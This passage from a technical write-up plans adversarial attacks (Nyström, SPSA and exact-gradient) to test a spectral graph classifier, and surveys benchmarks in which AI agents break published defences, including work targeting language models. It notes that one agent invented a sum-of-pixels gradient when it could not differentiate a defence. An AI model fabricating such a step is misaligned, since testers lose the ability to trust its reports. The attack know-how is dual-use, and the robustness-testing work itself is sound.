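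| Nyström gradients from five random starts | 5,001 | 7 hours | The classifier has a weakness near its own stored images | When doubling the steps adds fewer than five new errors |
| SPSA on 100 surviving images in one graph | 25,700 | 36 hours | The approximate gradient missed a weakness | After 100 steps |
| Exact gradients, 40 steps on each image | 40,000 | 2.3 days | An attacker with full knowledge can fool the classifier | When doubling the steps and adding restarts yields fewer than five new errors |

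Each test needs to cover only the images that survived the previous ones. If 600 images are left for the last test, it takes 24,000 eigenproblems and 1.4 days. A tester who only wants to check a particular accuracy claim can stop once a test brings measured accuracy below the claimed figure, since that refutes the claim.

The plan runs SPSA before the exact gradient only because 100 images share a graph. SPSA would need 640 times as many eigenproblems per image as a 40-step exact attack if each image were run separately. It mainly serves to detect faulty gradients. If it fools the classifier on several images that survived the Nyström attack, the tester should improve that attack before starting the next one, which takes days. If it finds no new errors among 100 randomly chosen survivors, it could still succeed on up to about 3% of all survivors, at 95% confidence. After the last test, the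 tester should compare SPSA with the exact gradient on the same 100 images. If SPSA alone succeeds on any image, that suggests close eigenvalues have made the gradient unreliable.

The last row does not apply to the thresholded model. For this model, the Nyström attack uses the smooth curve on its backward pass. SPSA becomes the main check, so SPSA should use more images or more directions.

At five seconds per eigenproblem, the full plan takes about four and a half days. If Lanczos and the adjoint method cut that to 0.1 seconds per eigenproblem, the plan takes just over two hours. The tester should first confirm on a few dozen altered images that Lanczos gives the same labels as a full decomposition.

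### The labour of writing an attack

When the computing takes only hours, the researcher's own work takes up most of the time. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to build their first working attack on SVD-GCN. Carlini and colleagues mention in their guidelines that the researchers who examined the 2018 conference defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them.

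AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the defences in original research code and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. The strongest single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. It also records where the agents got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent ran 31 of the 51 research implementations, made 22 of them differentiable, ran FGSM on 13 and extended FGSM to a multi-step attack on 11. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious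 smooth replacement. In one case, the agent invented a gradient that was the sum of the pixels. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

These figures almost certainly understate what agents can do now, because language models have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models rather than image classifiers.

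An agent attacking the spectral classifier would have the most trouble making it differentiable, the stage at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 9 of the 31 defences it could run. The Nyström formula provides a smooth replacement, so an agent given the formula mainly needs to write and debug ordinary code. The tester can confirm any example the agent finds by solving one eigenproblem. If the agent finds none, the tester should run the agent's attack on a deliberately fragile copy of the classifier, as in the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues, to check that the code works.
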